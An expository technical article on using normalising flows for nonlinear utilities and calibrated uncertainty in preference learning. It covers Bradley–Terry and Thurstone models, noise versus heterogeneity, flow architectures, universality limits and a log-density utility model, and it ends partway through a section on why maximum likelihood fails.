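# Normalising flows for nonlinear utilities and calibrated uncertainty in preference learning

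## Utilities, choices and three kinds of uncertainty

Preference learning uses statistical models to infer what people value from their choices and to predict their later choices. Most of the data are comparisons in which a person picks one of two options. Stanford's lecture slides *Human Preference Models* trace the field to Thurstone's research on food preferences in the 1920s and to the economics of the 1970s. Their examples range from drivers' choice of route to the training of language models. A normalising flow is a neural network that turns a simple probability distribution, such as a bell curve, into a complicated one whose density can still be computed.

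Researchers have used normalising flows in preference models to represent preferences too irregular for a simple formula and to measure reliably how uncertain the model's inferences are. A model's mathematical form determines which shapes of preference it can represent, but even a flexible model cannot identify the right shape unless people's choices contain enough information.

Suppose a person is choosing between two flats. Flat A costs 900 a month and is 30 minutes from work, while flat B costs 1,100 and is 10 minutes away. If she picks B, that suggests a 20-minute shorter commute matters more to her than 200 in rent. After a few dozen such choices, a learner (the person or program that fits the model) can estimate how she trades money against time and rank flats she has never compared. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian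 Processes*, call this object preference, because the learner works from features of the options. In label preference, the options are only names, such as "train" and "car", and the features describe the chooser (age, education, occupation).

### From utility to choice probability

A utility is a number that the model assigns to an option, higher when the person prefers the option more. AI developers call it a reward when they train a system on it. For a finite set of options, a utility that matches the person's strict preferences exists exactly when those preferences meet two conditions that Benavoli and Azzimonti set out: she never prefers both A to B and B to A, and if she prefers neither A to C nor C to B, then she does not prefer A to B.

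Real people break these rules, at least now and then. A random utility model allows for this by adding noise: the person picks the option with the highest sum of utility and a random term. Write u(x) for the utility of option x and W(x) for its noise. She picks x over x' when u(x) + W(x) exceeds u(x') + W(x'), which is the same as saying that W(x') − W(x) falls below u(x) − u(x'). If the noise is independent across options, the probability of that event is

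P(x preferred to x') = F(u(x) − u(x')).

Here F is the cumulative distribution function of the noise difference, as in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2025). F is usually called the link function, and it is an increasing function that turns a utility difference into a choice probability. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the cumulative distribution function of any symmetric continuous random variable can be used as F. Symmetry around zero guarantees that the probabilities of choosing x over x' and x' over x add up to one.

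Most models assume either Gumbel or normal noise. Gumbel noise, a skewed distribution used to model extreme values, gives the Bradley–Terry model, in which F is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−d)) of the utility difference d. Normal noise gives the Thurstone model, also called Thurstone–Mosteller or probit, in which F is the cumulative normal curve.

Suppose the flat-hunter's utility is −0.5 for every hundred of rent and −0.1 for every minute of travel. Flat A then has utility −7.5 and flat B −6.5, so B's is higher by 1. Bradley–Terry gives B a 73% chance of being chosen, and the Thurstone model, with its noise set to the same spread, gives 71%. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that the two models usually fit data almost equally well. It adds that Zermelo devised the Bradley–Terry formula for rating chess players in the 1920s,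 and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

Only differences in utility enter the formula, so adding 10 to the utility of every flat changes nothing. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual conventions for fixing this arbitrary constant, such as making all utilities sum to zero. The scale is also arbitrary, because doubling both the utilities and the spread of the noise leaves every probability the same.

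Noise in people's choices is useful because the size of a utility difference shows only in how often people choose against it. A perfectly consistent chooser would reveal that she ranks B above A, but not by how much. *Preferential Normalizing Flows* (Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami, 2024) proves a version of this for rankings, showing that as the noise vanishes, any increasing transformation of the true utility function explains the answers equally well.

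The formula also assumes, for any u, that if a person picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, she picks A over C at least as often as she makes either of those choices. Fang and colleagues give rock–paper–scissors as a counterexample, since no set of scores can reproduce a cycle.

### What a weighted sum leaves out

The flat-hunter's utility above is linear, meaning a weighted sum of features, so cutting a journey from 60 minutes to 50 is worth as much as cutting one from 15 to 5. Many people would barely notice the first saving but value the second highly. A utility with diminishing effects, such as the negative logarithm of travel time, gives the savings values of 0.18 and 1.10 respectively.

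A weighted sum also gives distance the same weight at every rent, so it cannot capture an interaction between the two features. Someone who pays 700 a month may have money left for a car and care little about distance, but at 1,500 she could not afford a car, and distance would matter more.

Separate favourites are harder still to represent. A person might happily take a studio in the centre (1,400 a month, 5 minutes) or a cottage in the country (600, 55 minutes), but dislike the suburb halfway between them (1,000, 30 minutes). Whatever the weights, the linear utility of a midpoint is the average of the utilities at the two ends, so it can never fall below both. The ideal point model is nonlinear, but it does not help either. Stanford's *Choice Model P2* explains that in this model a person picks the item closest to a point that represents her. With ordinary straight-line distance, the midpoint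 is never further from that point than the more distant of the two ends.

A nonlinear utility is any utility that is not a weighted sum of features, and flows are among the newer ways to fit one. Reward models for chatbots keep the Bradley–Terry formula and use a neural network to compute u from the prompt and the answer. Chu and Ghahramani introduced Gaussian processes to preference learning in 2005, as Benavoli and Azzimonti recount. These place a probability distribution directly over possible functions, and they provide both a nonlinear utility and an estimate of its uncertainty.

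Even a nonlinear utility function gives each option a single number, which cannot show that people disagree about that option. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a hypothetical chatbot for college applicants. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which benefits most users slightly but seriously harms the applicants who need it.

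If 80% of users choose other content and 20% choose the grant, Bradley–Terry fits a utility for the grant that is 1.39 (the logarithm of 80/20) lower than for the other content. But if the majority gains 1 unit from other content and the minority gains 10 from the grant, the grant's average utility is 1.2 higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited data on randomly drawn pairs, the fitted utility ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability of winning against the alternatives. This ranking does not reflect how strongly anyone feels.

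One proposal is to learn a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single value. An older approach mixes several Bradley–Terry models, one per group of people, but Fang and colleagues describe such mixtures as notoriously hard to analyse.

### One even split, three explanations

Suppose that two people compare flats A and B, and each picks a different one. The observed share for B is 50%.

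Perhaps both people are close to indifferent between the flats, and either might answer differently tomorrow. This is choice noise, the variation in one person's answers to the same question. Or perhaps one always wants the cheaper flat and the other always wants the nearer one, which is heterogeneity, a difference in utility between people. Or the even split may be an accident of asking only two people. If 80% of the population preferred B, a one-to-one split would still occur 32% of the time. In that case the learner should have epistemic uncertainty, its own uncertainty about the utility, which more data would reduce.

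| Explanation of the even split | Ask the same people again | Ask many more people |
|---|---|---|
| Choice noise | Each changes her answer about half the time | The share stays near 50% |
| Heterogeneity | Each repeats her answer | The share stays near 50% |
| Epistemic uncertainty | Little news about the population | The share moves to its true value, perhaps 80% |

Epistemic uncertainty can accompany either of the other two kinds, and it shrinks at a predictable rate as the sample grows. If a learner starts by treating every population share as equally plausible, its 95% credible interval should run from about 9% to 91% after one answer each way, and from about 40% to 60% after 50 answers each way. If those hundred answers come from a hundred anonymous people, they still can't show whether individuals waver between the options or the population is divided into two groups with fixed preferences.

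Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that no amount of anonymous data can show whether an even split between A and B comes from randomness in each person's answers or from disagreement between people. Suppose an answer for B scores +1, an answer for A scores −1, and each person has a lasting average score, with mean μ and variance τ across people. The share choosing B is (1 + μ)/2, so anonymous answers determine μ and nothing else. An even split means μ = 0, which is compatible with both τ = 0, where each person chooses A and B equally often, and τ = 1, where half the people always choose A and half always choose B.

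Asking the same person twice separates the cases. Saravanan and colleagues show that the rate at which two different people disagree, minus the rate at which one person disagrees with herself, equals τ/2. If everyone answers by coin toss, both rates are 50% and τ is 0. If people belong to two equal, settled camps, the rates are 50% and 0%, so τ is 1. The calculation assumes that the second answer depends on the person's lasting taste and not on the first answer. If people remember their first answers and repeat them to seem consistent, the calculation will count noise as lasting taste.

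Their model also includes forced ties, in which people who would have answered "neither" choose at random because they have to choose. This is distinct from the learner's ignorance, and only an option to abstain reveals how many such people there are. In simulations with matched answer shares, a rule given only anonymous choices did little better than chance at deciding whether to average the disagreement away, personalise or ask further questions. Using repeated questions and abstentions together recovered all three decisions. The simulated data were generated from the constructions in the proofs, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show how real annotators behave.

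Noise within one person's choices may have structure. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes a person who must say whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or a thousand strangers. She has two strong, conflicting priorities. When the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, she has no priority. Bradley–Terry and related models reduce each comparison to a single score difference, so they can give both choices the same near-even probability. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

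Papers do not always separate these sources. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) treats the random term as a private utility unique to each person, which moves heterogeneity into the link function. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) groups variation within and between people as "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning randomness in the data, and measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among three separately trained reward models. That grouping is reasonable for filtering out unreliable rewards but too coarse for deciding whether two users need different answers.

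### Calibration and the place of a flow

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. For example, among all the pairs of flats for which the model gives the first flat a 70% chance of being chosen, people should pick the first flat about 70% of the time. The same standard applies to epistemic uncertainty, where 90% intervals for a utility should contain the true value nine times in ten. Nobody can observe a true utility directly, so researchers can check this only on simulated people.

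A model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated if the order of the options is shuffled, but it is useless. Calibration also doesn't show that a model has the right explanation for people's choices. A forecast of 50% for A against B is equally correct if everyone chooses at random or if half the population always chooses A and the other half always chooses B.

A flow is useful here because it combines three properties that models rarely have together. Its shape is flexible, so it can have several peaks, long tails or curved ridges, whereas a normal distribution has a single symmetrical peak. The change-of-variables formula gives its exact density at any point, so a learner can compute how well the flow fits the data. It also produces samples quickly, by passing random numbers from a simple distribution through the network.

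A normalising flow can represent several parts of a preference model. Mikkola and colleagues (2024) used one for the utility itself. In their work, an expert compares possible values of an unknown quantity, and the utility is the logarithm of her belief density, the probability density she assigns to those values. A flow can instead represent the posterior, the learner's distribution over the model's parameters given the observed choices, in which case it describes epistemic uncertainty. If it represents the distribution of tastes across users, it describes heterogeneity. A one-dimensional flow can represent a utility curve for a single feature such as rent, a link function, or the distribution of scores for one option.

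## How a normalising flow works and what limits its flexibility

A flow's density comes from the change-of-variables formula, whichever part of a preference model the flow represents. This formula follows from the fact that moving probability neither creates nor destroys it.

### The change-of-variables formula

Suppose z is drawn from the standard normal distribution and x = exp(z). The density of z at 0 is 0.399, so z falls in an interval of width 0.01 around 0 with a probability of about 0.00399. The exponential function has slope 1 at z = 0, so it maps this interval to one of about the same width around x = 1. x falls in the new interval with the same probability, so the density of x at 1 is also 0.399.

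The point x = 2 corresponds to z = log 2, or 0.693, where the normal density is 0.314. The exponential function has slope 2 there, so it stretches an interval of width 0.01 to 0.02. The same probability now covers twice the length, so the density halves to 0.157. At x = 0.5, the matching z is −0.693, where the normal density is again 0.314, but the slope is 0.5, so the density doubles to 0.627. The transformation turns the symmetrical bell into a lopsided curve with a long tail to the right.

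For any smooth increasing map T with x = T(z), the rule is

p(x) = p(z) / T′(z), where z = T⁻¹(x).

With several dimensions, a volume takes the place of the interval. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, give the general form:

p(x) = p(z) / |det J(z)|, where z = T⁻¹(x).

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives of T. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which T scales a tiny volume around z. T must be invertible, and both T and its inverse must be differentiable, so x and z must have the same number of dimensions. For example, a flow over flats described by rent and travel time must start from two random numbers.

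A flow usually chains many simple maps together. Their determinants multiply, so each layer subtracts one term from the log-density, and computation grows in proportion to the number of layers. Papamakarios and colleagues explain that "flow" refers to samples moving through this chain from the simple base distribution to the complicated one, and "normalising" refers to the reverse direction, which turns data into normal noise.

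The direction in which a flow must be fast depends on how it is trained. A learner with samples from the target distribution maximises their average log-density under the flow, which requires running the flow backwards from data to noise. A learner that cannot sample from the target but can compute its density, at least up to a constant factor, draws samples from the flow and compares the two densities at those points. This requires running the flow forwards, and is usually the situation with a Bayesian posterior. An expert's comparisons provide neither samples from the expert's belief density nor values of that density, and Mikkola and colleagues warn that the probability mass of a flow fitted to comparisons may collapse or diverge.

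### Designs that keep the determinant cheap

Computing the determinant of a general D × D matrix takes on the order of D³ operations. For 100 dimensions, that is about a million operations per layer and data point at every training step. Designers therefore choose maps whose Jacobian determinant takes only about D operations to compute. Most of these maps have a triangular Jacobian, whose determinant is the product of its diagonal entries.

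In such a layer, an increasing one-dimensional map changes a single coordinate, and a neural network called the conditioner sets the map's parameters from other coordinates.

**Affine coupling** is the design of RealNVP, a flow that Dinh and colleagues published in 2017. Each layer copies some of the coordinates and uses them to scale and shift the rest. With two coordinates,

x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₂ · exp(s(z₁)) + t(z₁),

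where s and t are neural networks. Suppose for illustration that s(z₁) = z₁/2 and t(z₁) = z₁². The point z = (1, 0) then moves to x = (1, 1). The normal density at z is 0.097 and the layer enlarges volumes there by exp(0.5), or 1.65, so the density at x is 0.059. To go back, the computer reads z₁ = 1 directly from x₁, works out s and t again, subtracts the shift and divides by the scale. Squaring has no unique inverse, but the flow never needs one, because x₁ is still there to be squared again. Sampling and density evaluation are therefore equally cheap. The drawback is that each layer changes only some of the coordinates, so a useful flow needs many layers, with the coordinates swapped or rotated in between.

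**Neural spline flows** replace the scaling and shifting with a rising curve made of several pieces, typically ratios of two quadratic functions. The conditioner sets the points where the pieces meet and the slopes at those points. Inverting the curve means finding the right piece and solving a simple equation, so both directions remain fast in a coupling layer. Scaling and shifting a bell curve only gives another bell curve, whereas a spline can give it two peaks in a single step. *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (Draxler, Wahl and colleagues, 2024) shows that an affine layer can correct only the mean and variance of each coordinate, given the others. A spline can also correct the remaining departure from normality, so it can reach the same fit with fewer layers.

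Another way to build a rising curve is to train a network whose output is always positive and use that output as the slope. *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Wehenkel and Louppe, 2019) does this, integrating the slope numerically to get the curve. The determinant is easy to compute because the network already outputs the slopes, but inverting the flow requires a numerical search. The resulting flow beat the other flows built from monotonic networks on four of six density-estimation tasks.

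**Inverse autoregressive flows** use a conditioner that sets the map for coordinate i from the original noise z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁. When the flow generates a sample, all of the noise is available at once, so one pass through the network is enough. Computing the density at a point the flow did not generate is slow, because the computer must recover z₁ before it can set the map for z₂, and so on through all D coordinates. Computing the density of the flow's own samples is fast because their noise is already known. A learner that fits a posterior by sampling from the flow needs both fast sampling and fast density calculations for those samples.

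In a masked autoregressive flow, the conditioner takes in the finished values x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, so evaluating the density takes one pass and sampling takes D, the reverse of an inverse autoregressive flow. Wehenkel and Louppe associate masked flows with density estimation and inverse flows with posteriors.

**Sylvester flows** add a correction to the input:

x = z + A h(Bz + b).

Here A has D rows and M columns, B has M rows and D columns, and h is a smooth function that acts on each entry separately. Papamakarios and colleagues place these flows among the designs that use the matrix determinant lemma, which reduces the determinant of the full D × D Jacobian to that of a much smaller M × M matrix. With 50 dimensions and M = 5, for example, the computer only has to calculate a 5 × 5 determinant. Drawing a sample takes little computation and also gives the sample's density. But the inverse has no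 general formula, so finding the density of a point that the flow did not generate requires inverting the map numerically. A and B must also satisfy constraints that keep the map invertible.

**Conditional flows** use any of these designs and give the conditioner an extra input, such as a user's past answers. The flow then represents a different distribution for each value of that input. Because the flow doesn't transform this input, the determinant is calculated in the same way and the computational trade-offs stay the same.

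*Fast Simulation-Based Bayesian Estimation of Heterogeneous and Representative Agent Models* (Fen, 2022) uses a conditional flow to estimate macroeconomic models. The method draws parameter values from a prior distribution, simulates an economy with each set, and trains the flow to predict the parameters from the simulated data. Given real data, the flow returns a posterior over the parameters. One of the models has 10 parameters and 810 hidden variables at each time step. The method can estimate it from simulations without computing the probability of the data.

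| Design | Drawing a sample | Density at an arbitrary point |
|---|---|---|
| Affine coupling (RealNVP) | One pass | One pass |
| Spline coupling | One pass | One pass |
| Masked autoregressive | D passes | One pass |
| Inverse autoregressive | One pass | D passes |
| Sylvester | One pass | Numerical inversion |
| Conditional | As in the underlying design | As in the underlying design |

### What universality theorems promise

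A family of flows is universal if it can approximate any target distribution as closely as desired, usually under mild conditions on the target. Papamakarios and colleagues give a simple argument that suitable maps exist. For a target density that is positive everywhere, they replace the first coordinate of each point with its cumulative probability, meaning the probability of a lower value. They then replace the second coordinate with its cumulative probability given the first, and continue through the rest. If the conditional probabilities are smooth, the result is uniform over a cube. The same procedure maps a normal distribution to that cube, so following it with the reverse of the target's procedure gives a smooth, invertible map from the normal to the target.

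Each output coordinate of that map depends only on the matching input coordinate and the earlier ones, so an autoregressive flow can approximate the map if its conditioner and one-dimensional curves are flexible enough. Papamakarios and colleagues add that this result concerns what the flow can represent and does not guarantee how it will behave in practice.

Affine coupling flows are harder to analyse because a single layer can make only a simple transformation. *Universal Approximation for Log-concave Distributions using Well-conditioned Normalizing Flows* (2021) points out that one early proof works only if the data is padded with zeros. Nobody does this in practice, since it makes the Jacobian ill-conditioned, so tiny errors can grow into large ones. The paper's title names the narrower class of log-concave distributions. A log-concave density has only one peak, so this class excludes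 the preferences of the person who likes both the studio in the centre and the cottage in the country.

Another proof, by Koehler and colleagues in 2021, needs only three coupling layers. Draxler and colleagues found that the flow it constructs is volume-preserving, meaning that the determinant is the same everywhere. The proof shows convergence in Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass would have to move to match the target. A flow can be close to the target by this measure while its density is badly wrong. Draxler and colleagues prove that volume-preserving flows are not universal under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which maximum-likelihood training minimises. They also show that such a flow has exactly as many peaks as its base distribution, so with a normal base it has one. In a preference model that treats log-density as utility, errors in density are errors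 in utility, so convergence in Wasserstein distance is too weak a guarantee.

Their own theorem covers ordinary affine coupling layers and applies to every continuous density that is positive everywhere and has a finite mean and variance. For any such target, there is a sequence of flows, each one layer longer than the last, that turns the target into something ever closer to a standard normal. Every layer is well-conditioned, with a fixed limit on how much it can stretch or shrink distances.

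The proof adds layers one at a time, transforming data into noise. Each layer rotates the coordinates, then shifts and scales half of them to bring their mean towards 0 and their variance towards 1 for every value of the other half. If another layer could make no correction under any rotation, the distribution must already be standard normal. Each layer also lowers a loss that cannot fall below zero, so the possible improvement from another layer must shrink towards zero.

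The theorem does not give the number of layers needed for a desired accuracy. It measures closeness by the improvement available from one more layer. Draxler and colleagues conjecture that convergence in this sense implies convergence in Kullback–Leibler divergence, and their experiments are consistent with this, but they do not prove it. The proof also assumes that the target density is known and that each added layer is the best possible one. In practice, a learner has a finite sample and usually trains all the layers together by gradient descent, which may stop at a poor solution. Universality also does not remove the need for informative choices, because a universal family can closely approximate every utility that fits the learner's comparisons, including the wrong ones.

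### Islands, rings and steep maps

A continuous map cannot split the base distribution into separate pieces. A straight line connects any two points of a normal distribution, and the flow maps it to an unbroken curve with positive density all along it. If the target consists of two regions with zero density between them, the flow must still place some density between them.

A flow cannot produce a ring with an empty centre, for a related reason. Any loop in the plane can shrink to a point without leaving the plane, but a loop around a ring cannot shrink to a point without crossing the hole. The flow must either put some density in the centre or leave a thin cut through the ring. *Variations and Relaxations of Normalizing Flows* (2023) calls density that leaks outside the target "smearing".

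*Relaxing Bijectivity Constraints with Continuously Indexed Normalising Flows* (Cornish, Caterini and colleagues, 2019) proves that when the base and the target differ in their number of pieces or holes, the flow's bi-Lipschitz constant must grow without limit as the flow approaches the target. This constant is the largest factor by which a map stretches or shrinks the distance between two points. According to *Normalizing flow sampling with Langevin dynamics in the latent space* (2023), the Jacobian is also expected to explode in regions where a connected target has almost no mass.

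A one-dimensional case shows the size of the effect. Let the target be an equal mixture of two normal distributions, each with standard deviation 1, centred at −a and a. The increasing map from a standard normal distribution to this target has slope exp(a²/2) at the midpoint. The slope is about 90 when a = 3 and about 270,000 when a = 5.

For a utility, it is probably enough for the flow to fit the milder case, with peaks at −3 and 3. If log-density is the utility, each peak is 3.8 higher than the midpoint, and under the Bradley–Terry model a person has a 98% chance of choosing the peak over the midpoint. With peaks at −5 and 5, the chance of choosing the midpoint falls to about 1 in 134,000, so no realistic dataset could distinguish that utility from a somewhat flatter one. Leaked mass matters more when the flow describes a population, because mass between two separate groups of people represents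 people with intermediate tastes who do not exist.

A residual flow needs more layers to produce a steeper map, because each layer can stretch or shrink distances only by a limited factor. If that factor is 2, a slope of 90 needs at least 7 layers and a slope of 270,000 at least 19. Many more are needed in practice. Cornish and colleagues cite a report of 100 to 200 layers for simple two-dimensional densities. In their two-dimensional experiments, a residual flow with 10 layers visibly put probability mass outside the target, and one with 100 layers did better. *On the expressivity of bi-Lipschitz normalizing flows* (2021) studies the same restriction more generally and derives bounds on the fit from the Lipschitz constants of the map and its inverse.

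Most other flows have no such limit, but they can lose accuracy to rounding. In the example with peaks at −5 and 5, moving x by 0.1 near the midpoint changes z by less than 0.0000004, only about three times the spacing between neighbouring single-precision numbers near 1. If a layer stores the coordinate as a value near 1, rounding can erase most of the difference between two options.

According to Cornish and colleagues, Behrmann and colleagues found in 2020 that many common flows become numerically impossible to invert during training, even though they have an exact inverse in theory. The computed densities may therefore be unreliable. Limiting the bi-Lipschitz constant would prevent the problem but also reduce the range of targets that the flow can approximate.

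### Tails

The tails of a flow depend heavily on its base distribution. If a map stretches distances by at most a factor M, an output at distance r from the image of z = 0 must come from a z at least r/M from zero. With a normal base, the flow's tails are therefore no heavier than those of a normal distribution with M times the spread, however many layers the flow has. The map x = exp(z) produces a heavier tail only because its slope grows without limit.

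Spline flows often determine the tails even more directly. Papamakarios and colleagues note that a spline can default to the identity outside the interval its pieces cover, leaving each value there unchanged. In one dimension with a normal base, the log-density then falls as −x²/2 beyond the interval. Moving from 4 to 5 lowers it by 4.5, and moving from 9 to 10 lowers it by 9.5. If this log-density is used as a utility, the model predicts with increasing confidence that people dislike extreme options, even when nobody has compared any. A base with heavier tails, such as Student's t distribution, softens the decline, but its rate is still an assumption wherever there are no comparisons.

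### Mixtures and their cost

A mixture of K flows can model separate islands by giving each island its own flow. Its density is the weighted sum of the flows' densities, so it needs no bridge between the islands. It can also model a ring by combining two overlapping half-rings, neither of which has a hole. Pires and Figueiredo (2020), in *Variational Mixture of Normalizing Flows*, use a variational objective to train the K flows together with a neural network that estimates which flow each data point came from. They demonstrate the method on two synthetic datasets and one real one.

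The mixture needs K sets of flow parameters, and computing the density at one point requires evaluating all K flows. The learner must also choose K, and a point no longer corresponds to a single value of the base noise. Pires and Figueiredo credit Izmailov and colleagues with an alternative that takes less computation. It uses one flow whose base distribution is a mixture of normal distributions, so the base has several peaks before the flow reshapes it.

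Cornish and colleagues propose continuously indexed flows, which use an additional random number to select one map from a continuous family. Where one map would put probability mass in the wrong place, another can send it elsewhere. On several benchmark datasets, a 10-layer version of a residual flow outperformed an ordinary one with 100 layers. However, these flows lose the exact density, which is one of the main reasons to use a flow. Computing it would require integrating over every possible value of the additional number, so training uses a lower bound instead.

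### Other meanings of "flow"

*Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* (2024) and *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) both have "flow" in their names, but neither represents a utility by a normalising flow. Flow matching trains a neural network to give a velocity at every point, so that samples move gradually from one distribution to another. Nahim, Khan and Ju (2026), in *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as a way to train continuous normalising flows, which use this gradual movement instead of a stack of layers. *Preference Alignment with Flow Matching* applies it to pairs of outputs, moving samples from the ones people rejected towards the ones they preferred. The trained network generates options from the winner density, the distribution of chosen options, without estimating a reward function. In *FlowRL*, the word comes from generative flow networks,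 where it refers to probability mass passing through the successive steps of building an answer. FlowRL trains a language model to match a reward-weighted distribution of answers, so that the model keeps several good solutions instead of concentrating on the highest-scoring one.

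## A utility function written as the log-density of a flow

The most direct way to use a flow in a preference model is to make its log-density the utility function. Mikkola and colleagues proposed this in *Preferential Normalizing Flows* and knew of no earlier work that learned a flow from comparisons.

Their purpose was expert knowledge elicitation, which turns what an expert knows into a probability distribution that other people can use, often as the prior in a Bayesian analysis. Suppose a letting agent knows a city's flats well, and a statistician wants her joint distribution of rent and travel time to the centre. She would struggle to state it directly because people are poor at judging how strongly two quantities vary together, but she can say which of two flats is more typical of the city. If she finds a rent of 900 more plausible at 30 minutes than at 5, and a rent of 1,500 more plausible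 at 5 minutes than at 30, her answers show that rent falls as travel time rises.

The same mathematics can describe a person's tastes. A high density at a particular flat then means only that the person likes it, whether or not such flats are common. In their slides on the method, Mikkola and colleagues list both uses: eliciting prior distributions from experts and learning probabilistic reward models from human preferences.

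### How the model produces a ranking

The model describes each of the agent's answers in three steps.

1. Some outside process draws k candidates independently from a sampling density λ. This density need not resemble the agent's belief density p*, but it must be positive wherever p* is.
2. Each candidate x has the utility f(x) = log p*(x). The agent perceives this utility plus an independent random error, which follows an exponential distribution with rate s. The average error is 1/s, so a larger s means less noise.
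3. She picks the candidate with the highest total. To produce a full ranking, she sets that candidate aside and chooses again from the rest.

Exponential errors are never negative, which doesn't matter because only the differences between errors affect her choice. The logarithm reflects experiments suggesting that people perceive numerical magnitudes on a logarithmic scale.

The learner does not know p*, so it puts a flow T with parameters φ in its place. The change-of-variables formula then gives the modelled utility:

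f_φ(x) = log p_z(T⁻¹(x)) + log |det J(x)|,

where p_z is the base density and J is the Jacobian of the inverse map T⁻¹. Training means adjusting φ until the model makes the observed rankings probable. This requires the flow's density at candidates that the flow did not generate, so Mikkola and colleagues used coupling flows: RealNVP for two features and neural spline flows for more.

### The probability of a choice

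Suppose x has a utility lead of Δ over x′, with Δ ≥ 0. The weaker candidate x′ wins only if its error exceeds Δ plus the error of x. An exponential error exceeds Δ with probability exp(−sΔ). The exponential distribution has no memory: once an error has passed Δ, the excess follows the same exponential distribution as a fresh error. The excess of x′ and the error of x are then two independent draws from one distribution, so the excess is the larger half the time. The weaker candidate therefore wins with probability ½ exp(−sΔ), and

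P(x preferred to x′) = 1 − ½ exp(−sΔ).

If the density at x is four times the density at x′, the lead is log 4, or 1.386. With s = 1, exp(−Δ) is 1/4, and x wins with probability 1 − 1/8 = 0.875. The Bradley–Terry model with unit scale gives 4/5, or 0.80. Part of this gap arises because Bradley–Terry errors at unit scale are more spread out than exponential errors with s = 1. The last column of the table gives the Bradley–Terry errors the same variance as the exponential errors.

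| Density ratio | Exponential errors, s = 1 | Bradley–Terry, unit scale | Bradley–Terry, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 66.7% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 99.0% | 99.7% |

At equal variance, exponential errors make the expert more decisive than under Bradley–Terry when two options differ little in utility, but more likely to choose the worse option when they differ a lot. A single absurd answer therefore distorts the fitted utility a little less.

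With more than two candidates, the calculation fixes the error w of candidate x and asks whether every rival falls short. Rival xⱼ does so if its own error is below f(x) + w − f(xⱼ). Averaging over w gives

P(x wins) = ∫₀^∞ s e^(−sw) ∏ⱼ [1 − e^(−s(f(x) + w − f(xⱼ)))]₊ dw,

where the plus sign replaces negative values with zero. Multiplying out the product turns the integral into a finite sum of exponentials, so the learner needs no numerical integration. The normal errors of the Thurstone model offer no such shortcut.

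For three flats with densities in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1 and s = 1, the winning probabilities are 67%, 23% and 10%. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to several options, gives 57%, 29% and 14%.

Mikkola and colleagues compute the probability of a full ranking by multiplying the probabilities of the successive choices. The agent ranks these three flats in order of density with probability 2/3 × 3/4, or 50%. This product is exact if she makes new errors at each choice. If she instead formed one impression of each flat and kept it throughout, the probability would be 52%, so the simplification makes little difference here.

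### What the noise scale decides

Without errors, the agent's rankings would depend only on the order of the densities, so densities of 4, 2 and 1 would produce the same answers as 400, 2 and 1. The proof by Mikkola and colleagues uses Gumbel errors, for which a ranking's probability is a product of Plackett–Luce shares. As the errors shrink, the share of the best remaining candidate tends to 1. Any increasing transformation of the density leaves the same candidate on top at every stage, so the probability of the ranking from highest to lowest density tends to 1 under every such transformation.

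Errors supply the missing information, but only relative to their own size, because the choice probability depends on the product sΔ. A learner that sees one flat beat another in 87.5% of answers can conclude that sΔ = log 4. The density ratio is then 4 if s = 1, 2 if s = 2, and 16 if s = 0.5. All three fit the answers perfectly, and asking more questions cannot distinguish them.

More generally, if the true rate is s* and the learner assumes s, the best-fitting density is proportional to p*(x) raised to the power s*/s. Assuming twice the true rate halves the exponent, which doubles the variance if p* is Gaussian. The fitted density is too flat because the learner attributes some of the agent's noise to weak preferences.

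The choice of scale is a harmless convention in an ordinary utility model, but here it changes the probabilities. If the agent considered only two possible outcomes, the three versions above would give the more likely one a probability of 67%, 80% or 94%. Requiring the probabilities to sum to one fixes the constant that the learner may add to f, but not the scale. An absolute judgement, such as the agent's own estimate of the share of flats that rent for less than 1,000, would probably help to fix the scale.

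In their 2025 follow-up, Mikkola and colleagues state that exact identification requires the right noise family, meaning the shape of the error distribution, as well as the right noise level. Suppose one flat wins 87.5% of its comparisons with a reference flat and another wins 95%. The second flat's utility lead over the reference is 1.66 times the first's under exponential errors, but 1.51 times under Bradley–Terry. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change these ratios, so the wrong family distorts the shape of the utility function as well as its scale.

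### Why maximum likelihood fails

The obvious way to train the flow is to maximise the probability of the observed rankings. Mikkola and colleagues illustrate two ways this goes wrong, using flows fitted to only ten rankings.

In one of them, the probability mass collapses. If the agent's few answers are consistent with one another, the learner can always make them more probable by increasing the winners' lead. A lead of 3 gives a winning probability of 97.5% and a lead of 10 gives 99.998%, so no finite lead is best. A flexible flow can therefore overfit, improving its score by concentrating its mass in narrow spikes around the winners.

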